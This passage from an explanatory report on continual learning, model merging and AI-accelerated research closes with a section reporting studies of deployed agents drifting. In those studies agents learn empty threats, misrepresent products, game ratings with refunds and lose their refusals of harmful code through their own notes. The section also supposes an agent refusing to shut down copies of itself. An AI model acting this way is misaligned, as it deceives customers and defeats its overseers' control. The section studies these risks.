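Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*, merged three agents that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning from the same 7-billion-weight model. One specialised in coding, one in using tools and one in long documents. The coding agent's training had changed only 3.2% of the weights, while the other two had changed about half. If only one agent has changed a weight, averaging the three agents cuts that change to a third, which weakens what the agent learned.

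The original model averaged 48.7 on 12 tests. Using each of the three specialist agents only on the tests in its own field would give 64.4. A standard merging method that combines the agents' changes in fixed proportions scored 58.3. Yuan and colleagues averaged only the weights that several agents had changed, and kept or slightly amplified changes that a single agent had made. Their merged model scored 66.6, slightly better than the three specialists. They expect more clashes with many more agents, because more changes would fall on the same weights.

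Specialists are harder to merge when they have moved further from their common starting point. *Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) used six specialists, including one for general reasoning and one for business tasks that involve tools. Each was trained on examples at large scale and then with reinforcement learning. The table shows what share of the specialists' average gain over the starting model each merged model kept.

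| Method | Gain kept (%) |
|---|---|
| Training on the specialists' correct answers | 10.7 |
| Averaging all the weights | 24.1 |
| Plain distillation from all six | 30.0 |
| Best weight-merging method | 42.3 |
| Best earlier distillation method | 79.8 |
| Liang and colleagues' method | 97.0 |

The student starts with the average of all seven models' weights, which makes it similar enough to each specialist to learn from them. It then writes its own answers, and the specialist in each field corrects its token probabilities. Most practice questions are ones the specialist answered correctly and the starting model did not. A frozen copy of the averaged model acts as a seventh teacher to limit the loss of existing abilities. In a short final stage, the student trains further on fields where it still lags.

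The other methods show how updates can conflict. Plain distillation lowered the score on business tasks with tools from 72.9 to 69.3, even though one of the six teachers specialised in those tasks and scored 74.6. The absolute gains at stake were small, since the specialists averaged 73.7 points in their own fields and the starting model averaged 70.1. The final student beat its teacher only in visual perception, so it combined the six specialists' abilities but gained little beyond them.

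A merged model can get further ahead of its teachers if it keeps practising. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), a small model learned four kinds of reasoning task from four specialists and from its own answers, which a program could check. The method strengthens the part of the model's learning from its own answers that points in the same direction as the specialist's training. The model scored 58.8, about 14 points above the specialists' average, while practice without specialists reached 47.7. This result may not carry over to jobs where no program can check the answers.

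Companies use merging in products too. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that combines twelve specialists in areas such as mathematics, search and safety. Each practice example goes to only one specialist, so the computation needed for teaching doesn't grow with the number of specialists. But twelve is far fewer than 10,000, and the developers chose and trained these specialists to be combined.

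The most systematic study of numbers suggests that returns fall quickly. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, tested 10,866 merged models, with up to nine specialists each and between 0.5 and 72 billion weights. The average error in predicting text followed the formula

error = floor + A / (k + b)

Here k is the number of specialists, while A and b are constants for a given model size. Five specialists gave about 85% of the improvement that nine gave, and six gave about 90%. Merging more specialists can't reduce the error below a floor, which was lower for larger models. If b is zero, going from one specialist to ten removes 90% of the error above the floor, and adding another 9,990 removes at most the remaining 10%.

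This formula predicts smaller gains than the power law above, under which skill keeps growing without limit. It describes methods that combine weights without further training, so it may not apply to distillation or to a model that trains on all the copies' experience.

### Sharing experience instead of weights

A developer can collect the copies' experience and train one model on it instead of merging their weights. Cursor did this with its users' coding sessions. In *Sharing is Caring* (2025), separate models exchange their attempts at problems as readable text. Each model chooses which of the others' attempts to learn from and can train on them as if they were its own.

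Robots provide the clearest test of whether more copies help. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), up to 96 robots practised a task and sent their recordings to a shared model. When a robot failed, the software took up to three seconds of recording from just before the failure and searched other robots' successful attempts for similar moments. The model then trained more often on what the successful robots did at those moments, and the whole fleet received the updated model.

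The success rate for packaging a phone rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, which means 2 failures in 120 trials instead of 25. Across five tasks, final success rates ranged from 93.3% to 99.2%. Larger fleets generally did better when each robot practised for the same length of time. The robots in these trials had not supplied any training data, so what was learned carried over to new machines.

The robots didn't learn entirely by themselves, since human experts had trained the starting model, and people judged each attempt and reset the objects during the experiment. Each fleet also learned only one task, so the experiment shows that pooling makes a system more reliable at one job but doesn't show that it can master many. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) comes closer to Patel's third premise. Its 16 robots trained one model on eight tasks, including restocking groceries, and the model reached an average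 success rate of 95%. People sometimes stepped in to correct the robots, and the model learned from those corrections too.

Agents can also pool their notes. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), agents with frozen weights stored lessons from corrections and verdicts on their work, and solved 22 of 84 previously unsolved tasks. The lessons also helped when given to a different model, so an organisation could pass one agent's experience to all its other agents.

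### What the millionth copy adds

Many copies will learn the same thing. If a problem comes up in a fraction p of sessions, the chance that at least one of N independent sessions includes it is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Once the copies have met the common problems, adding more copies mainly turns up rare ones. If a problem comes up once in 1,000 sessions and each copy runs one session, 1,000 copies have a 63% chance of meeting it at least once, and 10,000 copies are almost certain to. If a problem comes up once in a million sessions, 10,000 copies have a 1% chance of meeting it, and a million copies have a 63% chance.

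In December 2025 Patel doubted that pooling what copies learn would matter much in some jobs. The first 1,000 AI consultants would each learn a lot, the next 1,000 would learn less, and the millionth might see nothing important that the others had missed. Rare cases matter more in medicine or aviation, where one unusual failure can kill people. What copies of one model learn probably also overlaps more than what different people learn, because the copies start with the same knowledge and tend to try the same things.

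Encountering a problem is useful only if the system finds out whether it handled the problem well. Even in coding, where feedback is fast, Jackson and colleagues call the signal from users noisy and say that large batches are needed to show progress. They expect longer tasks to bring less frequent but clearer feedback, since the user will judge a complete result. But a consultant's client may never learn whether different advice would have worked better, and collecting 10,000 such cases doesn't supply that information.

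Much of the experience is also confidential. A law firm may not want its agent's lessons to reach a rival that uses the same model. Merging weights avoids sharing the raw sessions, but the merged weights may still contain facts from them. Exchanging attempts as readable text would expose the client's work directly. If the developer removes everything specific to the client, the lesson may lose the detail that made it useful. Patel expects developers to find a way to pool the separate versions, but agrees that this may be harder than updating the weights for one user.

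### The Goodhart Singularity

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) uses this law to argue that an AI system trying to improve inside a data centre would get better at its developers' tests without improving as much at the work the tests stand for.

The argument starts from the claim that getting good at most things takes practice. For most jobs, the training text contains descriptions and advice but no record of someone doing the work. A model can read many biographies of presidents without learning how to win an election. Code is an exception, because the text of a program is the work itself. Reed argues that learning more efficiently from each example wouldn't help if there are no relevant examples.

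Simulated practice has a similar problem, since somebody has to judge the results. Even in coding, Reed notes, project maintainers would reject almost half of the changes that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a well-known test. Some information also doesn't exist until people act. Nobody can look up how customers will respond to a product they have never been offered, and the customers may not know themselves. Reed therefore expects broad superintelligence to require slow and expensive contact with the real world.

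Reed argues mainly against the idea that AI research inside a laboratory would be enough. Patel's argument starts from deployment, and Reed cites it as a version of the same view. Reed and Patel disagree mostly about speed.

Large deployments can provide a lot of real practice in parallel. A reader's comment on *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* imagines a company running tens of thousands of copies. The copies might need 1,000 times as much data as a person to learn a skill, but could still learn it sooner because together they collect so much. The company could also notice which skills its agents lack and have other agents build exercises for them. The comment notes that this approach has limits, since nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars.

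This reply works well when there are many similar cases and results come quickly. The fleet of 96 robots could fail at packaging a phone and try again a few minutes later. Extra copies help less when cases are plentiful but results are slow. A bank's agents could assess 10,000 loans in a day, but the bank would wait years to see which borrowers repaid. If each result takes a year, ten rounds of trying a method, seeing the result and revising the method take ten years, however many copies there are. Cursor's five-hour cycle would allow about 1,750 rounds in a year.

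Reed also doubts that an isolated laboratory could develop a very good learning algorithm, because it would lack varied, real problems to test it on. That objection is weaker against companies whose products people already use for many kinds of work, though these companies still see only part of most jobs. A model may help draft a contract, for instance, without its developer finding out how the negotiation ended.

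### Breadth, height and speed

The word "functionally" in Patel's conclusion covers three outcomes. The first is wide competence, where a single system does most jobs about as well as a trained person. The second is superhuman ability in each field, and the third is a fast transition, taking months instead of decades. The table shows what each would require.

| Outcome | Learning on the job | Merging | Other conditions |
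|---|---|---|---|
| Wide competence | Can be slow if there are many copies | Must work across many jobs | Access to real work in each field |
| Superhuman ability in each field | Must continue beyond the human level | Helps, but is not always necessary | Feedback that can recognise better-than-human work |
| Fast transition | Must need little experience or have very many copies | Must work quickly and repeatedly | Quick results, enough computing power, rapid adoption and no missing algorithm |

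Wide competence needs Patel's first three premises but not the fourth, since the developers could keep improving the algorithms along the way. Merging supports this outcome most directly, because Liang and colleagues combined the abilities of six specialist models into one with little loss. No person has ordinary professional skill in every field, and a system that did might spot connections between fields that human specialists miss. But it would not be a superintelligence, because it would not far exceed the best people in those fields.

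Superhuman ability doesn't always require merging. A chess program can surpass every human by playing against itself, because the rules determine who won. In a job without such rules, a system that learns from human approval may stop improving once its work is too good for people to judge. To reach superintelligence by Patel's route, the copies would have to keep improving beyond that point in nearly every field, so the first two premises are not enough.

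A fast transition depends on all four premises. The copies would gain the equivalent of 40 working years of experience a day only if they learned as much per hour as a person does and merging lost none of it. The agents tested so far captured at most about a quarter of what they could have gained from experience. Speed also depends on how soon results arrive, so fields with fast and reliable feedback, such as coding, could advance much sooner than fields where results take years.

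### An advantage for the leader

If use makes a model better, the company with the most users may pull ahead. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel predicts that the returns to being ahead will accelerate. The best model attracts more people, who give it harder work and more feedback, which improves it further.

He also expects pressure to release models early. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 but didn't release it to the public until June. If models learned mainly from deployment, a competitor with a weaker model could spend those four months learning from customers. A company that held a model back for more safety work would give competitors the same advantage.

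In December 2025, Patel was less worried about one company gaining a runaway lead. He expected the first version of continual learning to be limited, and rivals to work out how to copy it. Earlier advantages of this kind, such as data from chat users, had done little to reduce competition between the leading companies.

How much a lead in experience improves a model again depends on how sharply returns diminish. With the illustrative exponent of 0.1, a company with ten times its rival's experience would have a model only 26% more skilled, and twelve months of deployment instead of eight would add 4%. With an exponent of 0.5, those gains would be 216% and 22%. So if returns diminish as sharply as Patel suggested in 2025, releasing a model four months early adds little skill. Even a small difference could matter commercially, though, if most customers choose the best model.

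Customers may also find it harder to switch AI providers. Patel compares switching to firing an employee with months of experience at the company and training a replacement from scratch. He expects AI companies to offer discounts to customers who let models train on their work, and perhaps to withhold the best models from those who refuse. Reed thinks organisations with records of real work have more bargaining power than they realise, though AI companies could enter their industries and collect the data themselves.

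Customers would lose less by leaving if their agents kept lessons as text notes, which they could take to another provider.

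## Would better memory speed up AI research, and does that research need it?

AI research differs from other jobs an agent might learn because its results can make the agent better at learning. Suppose an agent spends Monday comparing two ways to train notes into a model's weights. One method scores two points higher, but the difference disappears when the agent repeats the run with a different random seed. If the agent remembers that lesson, on Tuesday it measures the random variation first and wastes less time on false improvements. A month later it finds a method that loses less old knowledge. Its developer installs that method in the agent, which then learns more from every experiment, including those on learning.

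Subramani and colleagues argue that automating AI research would very likely mean automating continual learning as well. Building better ways for agents to update themselves after release is a significant part of AI research, so an AI that could do all of it could do this part. They distinguish between learners that only direct their own learning and learners that also design it. People can seek out useful experience but can't edit how their brains store it, while an automated researcher could do both.

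This argument shows that an automated researcher would work on continual learning, but not that it would need continual learning first. A model with frozen weights could design a memory system it lacks, as an engineer can design a hearing aid without wearing one. Subramani and colleagues think memory matters for a separate reason. Agents as a group gather research experience much faster than any person, yet none had become as good at whole research projects as capable people become after years of practice.

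In 2025, an experimental system called the Self-Improving Coding Agent ran a small version of the loop. It edited its own code and the logic that directed its calls to a language model, tested the result, and edited again. Its success rate on a random subset of problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to 53%. Each edit came from an agent that earlier edits had improved, so the gains fed into later edits.

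But the language model inside the agent never changed. The edits included better tools for changing files and finding code, which human developers also build. The starting score of 17% left plenty of room for such improvements. The benchmark also scored every version automatically, which is rarely possible in research.

### How long one round takes

The speed of such a loop depends partly on its generation time, the time it takes to go round once. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published by the research organisation Forethought, argues that earlier models of AI improving AI neglected it. Those models usually treat improvement as continuous:

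dA/dt = kAʳ

Here A measures the AI's ability, k is a constant, and r sets how strongly ability feeds back into progress. If r is 1, ability grows exponentially. If r is greater than 1, ability becomes infinite at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. For example, if r is 2, k is 1, A starts at 1 and the unit of time is 120 days, ability becomes infinite after 120 days.

AI systems actually improve in steps, so Ord uses a different pair of equations:

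Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

tₙ = T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ

Aₙ is ability after n rounds, f(A) is the improvement from a round that starts at ability A, Tₙ is the length of round n, and tₙ is the time at which it ends. If f(A) = A² and every round takes 120 days, ability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 over five rounds. This growth is extremely fast, but ability only doubles in the first 120 days and is still finite on every later date.

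Ord proves that ability becomes infinite by some date exactly when the lengths of all the loop's rounds add up to a finite time and the improvements add up without limit. Large improvements can't make up for rounds that stay long, because the loop has to complete infinitely many rounds before that date.

Now compare two companies. The first releases a new model every 120 days, and each is 50% better than the last. The second updates its model every day and gains 0.1% each time. After 120 days the first company's model has improved by 50% and the second's by about 13%. The time each company needs to double its model's ability is

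doubling time = T / log₂(Aₙ / Aₙ₋₁)

This gives 205 days for the new models and 693 days for the daily updates. The second company would need to gain about 0.34% a day to keep up.

If each new model instead halves the time needed to build the next one, the rounds take 120, 60, 30 and 15 days, and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into 240 days. If the rounds shrink more slowly, to 120, 60, 40 and 30 days (120 divided by the round number), a thousand rounds take about 900 days, and the total keeps growing without limit, so there is no singularity.

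Rounds might also have a minimum length. If a training run can't take less than 30 days, the first company completes four rounds in 240 days, and its model is then about five times as able as at the start. After that, ability doubles every 51 days, which is fast but ordinary exponential growth.

Ord thinks such a limit is likely. Some loops take seconds, such as an agent rewriting the software around it. Improving the main training run takes months, and a new technology for making chips can take decades. The fastest loops improve only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so their gains would soon run out if nothing else improved. If a daily update adds 1% of the starting ability on the first day and each later update adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds 2%. Gains would probably level off in a similar way if an agent kept rewriting its own software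 around an unchanged model.

AI that speeds up AI research could be dangerous even if the rate of progress never approaches infinity. Ord points out that a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress every year.

### Daily updates in *AI 2027*

The *AI 2027* scenario gives the fast loop a large role. Once its fictional leading company moves from weekly to daily updates, each day's model learns from data that the previous day's model produced. The model also does much of the company's AI research, so a better model today can help design tomorrow's training.

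A round in Ord's sense is complete only when the updated system improves the next update. Cursor's even more frequent updates didn't meet this condition, because people designed the training. Even in the scenario, daily training doesn't replace every slower step. For example, a new architecture may need a new main training run before anyone can see how well it works.

Daily updates could still help a research agent considerably. The agent could use a lesson from a failed experiment the next morning. If the weights changed only with the next model, the project might end before they included that lesson. However, notes can already preserve many such lessons from one day to the next.

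### Ability that models may already have

Samuel Knoche argues that an advance in memory could let current models use more of the ability they already have. Models know a great deal and learn quickly within a session. If researchers could carry what a model learns in a session into its weights, skills from one long task would be available in the next, and the model could improve a great deal without becoming larger.

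Knoche thinks that learning in the weights could speed up progress, especially on long tasks, much as reinforcement learning did by teaching models to reason at greater length. The length of software task that models can complete had been doubling about every seven months, and from 2024 the doubling time fell to perhaps four or five months. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, let agents use up to 8 million tokens per task at a time when Claude Opus 4.5 had a context window of 200,000 tokens. One task could therefore fill the window 40 times, with a risk of losing details each time the context was compacted.

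There is good evidence that the software around models doesn't bring out all their ability. The Self-Improving Coding Agent tripled its score with the same language model. In Continual-ARC, GLM's notes saved far more on familiar puzzles once someone told it what to store. But they saved little on puzzles with new rules, and research consists largely of new problems.

A model might also need training before a new kind of memory helped it. Books, articles and code seldom show someone failing, getting feedback and improving over several months, so a model trained mainly on such text might be poor at choosing what to remember. In that case, developers would first have to create or collect better examples, and the model's abilities could improve gradually.

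### Research with fixed weights

Models already do a good deal of AI research without changing their weights. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well models choose experiments and interpret the results. They wrote eight research problems and kept the details secret. In an example problem that they did not use in the test, the model has to choose the best 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of 5 billion in nine languages.

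The model being tested describes each experiment in words. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 chip and reports back. This keeps skill at programming largely out of the result. Each attempt may use 40 hours of chip time over at most 120 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same conditions, and compared the models with the best human attempt at each problem:

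compute multiplier = chip time the expert needed / chip time the model needed

Both times are for reaching the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a run with a human expert. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight problems, but leaving that problem out for everyone hardly changed the result.

The multiplier of the leading models had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The recent change is therefore mostly in how quickly models reach a good result.

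Opus 5.5 did have some memory in this test, since it could keep notes in files and reread the reports on its earlier experiments. Newer models also make better use of a long run. 43% of Claude Fable 5.1's runs were still improving after 30 hours of chip time, compared with 21% of GPT-5's. But each model's six attempts at a problem were separate, so the test didn't measure whether lessons from one attempt help in the next.

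TasteVal therefore shows that fixed weights are enough for a project of about five days with a clear score, but not that they would be enough for a two-year research programme. The human experts brought years of experience, but they had little opportunity in five days to show how much they could still learn.

Mathematical research offers an even clearer success. A minimum spanning tree is the set of connections with the smallest total length that links every point in a network. In November 2026 Khanna, Putterman and Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, which solved a problem open for decades. Their algorithm makes no random choices, and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated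 by AI", namely GPT-6.2 Astra. The three researchers verified, simplified and clarified the work.

The released GPT-6.2 Astra has frozen weights, but its context window can easily hold a research paper and many failed attempts at a proof. If the work took several sessions, notes or the researchers could carry the ideas from one to the next. Researchers clearly did this for *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026). They developed the ideas behind two theorems in discussions with ChatGPT-6 Astra and then checked everything.

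Published papers are also a very good form of external memory. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), another paper written with the help of GPT-6.2 Astra, cited the new spanning tree algorithm within the same month. A model with no memory of the discovery can build on it by reading the paper. This works less well for knowledge that researchers don't publish, such as which approaches failed and why.

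New models can speed up research even if none of them learns on the job. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours of working time to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The improvement came from replacing one model with another, the slower of the two loops in the example above.

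### Which weaknesses would memory fix?

Models do worse on research tasks that lack a clear score. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% when graded against that standard, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, though the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, struggled to pick out the key findings, and preferred their own output to better human work. However, two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

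TasteVal gives weak evidence of the same problem. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of their problems, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the fall could be due to chance, and the human experts had worked with the scores available. The transcripts also show that Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real, while the humans who made the strongest attempts measured the random variation at the start.

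Choosing a good question seems harder for models than designing a study to answer it. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models' work with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. Anthropic gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and compared their choices with experienced researchers' preferences. Claude Fable 5 matched those preferences 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic estimates that another researcher would match them 77% of the time.

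The evidence on originality is less clear. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the solutions that models submitted, and found none with a component new to the literature. They also found none in about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. But the human experts' submissions had no new component either, so five days on a well-defined problem may be too little time to invent one.

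Better memory could help with some of these faults. An agent could keep a note to measure the random variation before comparing methods. It might also learn from a record of its projects that its second attempt is usually better than its first. Learning which questions are worth asking is harder, because the answer may take years to emerge. Companies replace their models faster than that, so the lesson would have to be passed on through several models.

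Better memory could make an agent's preference for its own output more harmful. If the agent wrongly concludes that its method beat the alternatives, it will store that conclusion and use it to design the next experiment. Human researchers make this mistake too, but colleagues and rivals often correct them. A research loop that runs without people would need some other way to catch the error before many later experiments depend on it.

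Even a few remaining weaknesses in AI could slow the feedback loop if people still have to do part of the research. Jaffe and Sherburn apply their results to an economic model by Cunningham and colleagues of when AI could sustain progress in algorithms without more human effort. If AI directs all the research, progress sustains itself for most of the values the economists consider plausible. If a third of research spending still goes to people, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

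### The forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts several times in 2026. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

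The November change was much larger. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

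Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-times speed-up due to AI, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Even their most aggressive forecast from August gave less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

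Other measures progressed more slowly than the scenario predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that quantitative measures were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they raised that figure to about 75% in July.

The November forecast rests on several methods, each with its own date for the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date |
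|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point of general capability | July or December 2027 |
| Match the group's full model to METR's estimate | February 2027 |

None of these methods has a separate term for memory or continual learning. The first four extend trends in how much AI helps with research, whatever the cause. The full model also accounts for automation speeding up later progress, and it gives a later date when it must also match a slower pace in May 2026. The forecast therefore doesn't depend on a particular memory advance, and the superhuman researcher could arrive on schedule without one if models keep improving at research with fixed weights and text notes.

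The forecast depends indirectly on continual learning, because the milestone includes everything the job requires. Human researchers remember for years what their team tried, and they get better at choosing what to try next. If AI researchers can't use notes, code and papers to make up for lacking this experience, companies will keep some human researchers and progress will fall below the trend before it reaches the milestone. Present speed-ups can't rule this out, because people still supply the long-term memory. A new memory method could also bring the date forward.

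Changing one input can also shift the forecast dates by more than a year. When Jaffe and Sherburn put TasteVal's rate of improvement into the AI Futures Project's August model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. The change also raised from 51% to 88% the chance that better choice of experiments would be enough on its own to make each doubling of research speed arrive sooner than the last. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the rate measured on their small problems also holds for large-scale research. Ord adds that doublings can keep getting faster without ability going to infinity, and that measurements over a limited period can't show whether it will.

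## How could a model's goals or behaviour change while it is in use?

Suppose the programmer's assistant also starts writing to customers whose invoices are overdue. Customers pay three weeks after a polite reminder, but only three days after a threat of legal action that the company has no intention of taking. If the assistant learns from results, it will learn to make empty threats, although nobody asked it to deceive anyone.

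Developers can choose training material to encourage good conduct before release, but an agent that keeps learning during use learns from whatever its tasks reward. It might also reconsider its goals and save the conclusion, pick up values from other copies of itself, or store false information planted by an outsider. Researchers have measured the effects of bad rewards and planted memories. The claims about reflection and about values spreading between copies rest mostly on argument.

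### When the job rewards bad conduct

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for electronics. GPT-4o-mini played 20 buyers with different personalities, who compared two pitches for the same product, commented on both and chose one. El and Zou then trained each model on the pitches that most buyers preferred. In another version, the model also learned to predict the buyers' comments.

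With the comments included, the trained Llama beat the original in 55.9% of comparisons. Human participants also preferred its pitches, in 520 of 925 comparisons, so what it learned in training works on real buyers. But the share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, even though it was instructed to stay truthful. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as soft silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone.

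The increase is about three more misleading pitches per thousand, after one pass through 1,024 products. Some other effects were larger. When El and Zou trained Qwen to write popular social media posts, the share containing false information rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, though for Llama it fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. Across sales, election statements and social media, harmful behaviour increased in nine of ten combinations of model and type of harm. An agent that learned from its sales for months would be under pressure to mislead customers for much longer, but the experiment doesn't show how much it would misrepresent products as a result.

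One remedy is to change the reward, for instance by counting complaints and returned goods against the agent. Changing the reward worked for Cursor, whose coding model's faults showed up in figures the company was watching. But counting complaints and returns could miss an empty threat, because a customer who pays up after one may never complain.

An agent with frozen weights can learn the same lessons through its notes. A common rule is to store a strategy if it led to success, which *TAME* (2026) writes as

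Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ ∪ {(q, s) : r > δ}

M is the memory store, q is the request, s is the agent's strategy, r is the task score, and δ is the score a strategy must beat to enter the store. The rule doesn't consider how the agent got its score. If r depends on fast payment, the empty threat goes into the store and the polite reminder doesn't. TAME warns that repeated selection like this can fill a store with untrustworthy shortcuts unless the system also checks whether a strategy deserves trust.

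In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) ran a customer-service agent through 100 rounds with simulated users, testing it on ten queries every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly got much worse. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund shortly before and received a high rating. It then treated refunds as the way to get high ratings.

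The researchers also gave seven leading models of 2025 written memories in which a shortcut had earned good feedback. In one case, a medical agent with memories of reassurance working well told a user who had been shot to take deep breaths. On average, the models acted against the interests of the user or the business in 71.8% of the 40 cases, and in none without the memories. The researchers wrote the memories to make the shortcut tempting, so the result shows that memories can mislead capable models, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in practice.

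Biased user feedback can make a model with memory less safe over time. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) simulated users who praised risky shortcuts and complained about cautious answers, and stored each exchange for the next round. Over three rounds, the average share of unsafe responses from nine models rose from about 75% to 88%. (The paper's text gives 71.6% for the first round, but its detailed results average 75.4%.) Without the feedback, the share rose from 76% to 80%. The first-round rates were high partly because the memories already contained misleading advice. On questions about subjects such as health and finance, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers 67% of the time in the first round with these memories and 27% without them. But on tasks with tools, the two models also tested without memory did about as badly, so memory doesn't explain those failures.

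A model's goals or behaviour can also change too slowly for anyone to notice. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes drift that builds up over hundreds or thousands of interactions, although no single step looks unusual. It cites a simulation in which behaviour diverged markedly after about 1,000 interactions, but treats that number as a rough estimate because real work may vary more or less than simulated work.

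### Harmless work that weakens refusals

An agent can become less safe even when its work is harmless and the feedback is fair. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent, built on the large open model Qwen3-Coder-480B, repair ordinary software bugs for three rounds and write down the strategies it had learned. They then gave it requests for harmful code. Before the repairs, it had refused 99.4% of these requests. With the same weights but its own notes in the context, it refused 54.4%, and the share for which it produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

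Shao and colleagues suspect that agents rely too much on past experience without reflecting on it. Notes full of advice on completing coding tasks may encourage a model to complete whatever coding task comes next. Telling the agent that its memories were "for reference only" and that it had to decide for itself undid part of the damage, but far from all of it. The instruction raised refusals to 66.9% and, in the test with tempting shortcuts, cut bad conduct from 71.8% to 51.4%.

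Training the weights on material that contains nothing explicitly harmful can have a similar effect. In a method called Absolute Zero, a model invents coding problems and learns by solving them. Shao and colleagues tracked two models, each with 7 billion weights, over 200 steps of this training and found that their safety declined gradually.

One explanation is that a model first learns to predict huge amounts of text, and safety training then changes its weights relatively little. According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), further training tends to pull the weights back towards where they were before safety training, so an update has to counteract that pull as well as teach the new task. Slides by Chan in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* describe an extreme case. Jack Morris trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on a small collection of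 web text, and this was enough to turn it back into something like a plain text predictor that no longer behaved like an assistant.

Some training examples may make a model drift away from safe behaviour faster than others. *Continual Safety Alignment* finds that a model trained on examples with moderate gradients stays about as robustly safe as the original. If this holds for large models, a developer could use gradients to leave out the most damaging examples without knowing in advance what harm they would do.

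### When an agent reflects on its aims

An agent may question its instructions while it works. If it saves its conclusion, every later session can start from it.

Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, argues that memory will affect an AI's alignment, meaning how well its aims and conduct match what people intend. Herd expects companies to give agents memory, because an agent that can't learn would be hard to use for complicated work. An agent that remembers solutions will store useful facts, such as which folder a report belongs in. But it could also store skills for hiding its actions, or beliefs such as "LLM agents are a type of person." Herd thinks preventing the learning that changes alignment would be desirable but difficult.

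A new belief can change an agent's behaviour even if its values stay the same. Suppose developers have trained an agent never to harm people, and its job includes shutting down faulty copies of itself. At first, it treats the shutdowns as routine maintenance. If it then concludes that the copies are people and saves that conclusion to memory, it may refuse later shutdowns because they would break its rule against harming people.

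When Herd made this argument in April 2025, no agent he knew of had the kind of self-directed long-term memory he was worried about. Commercial agents now write and reorganise their own notes, so his forecast about memory has largely come true. Herd calls the effect of this memory on an agent's values very hard to predict. He thinks shaping an agent's aims before they become hard to change might turn out to be fairly easy or effectively impossible for developers.

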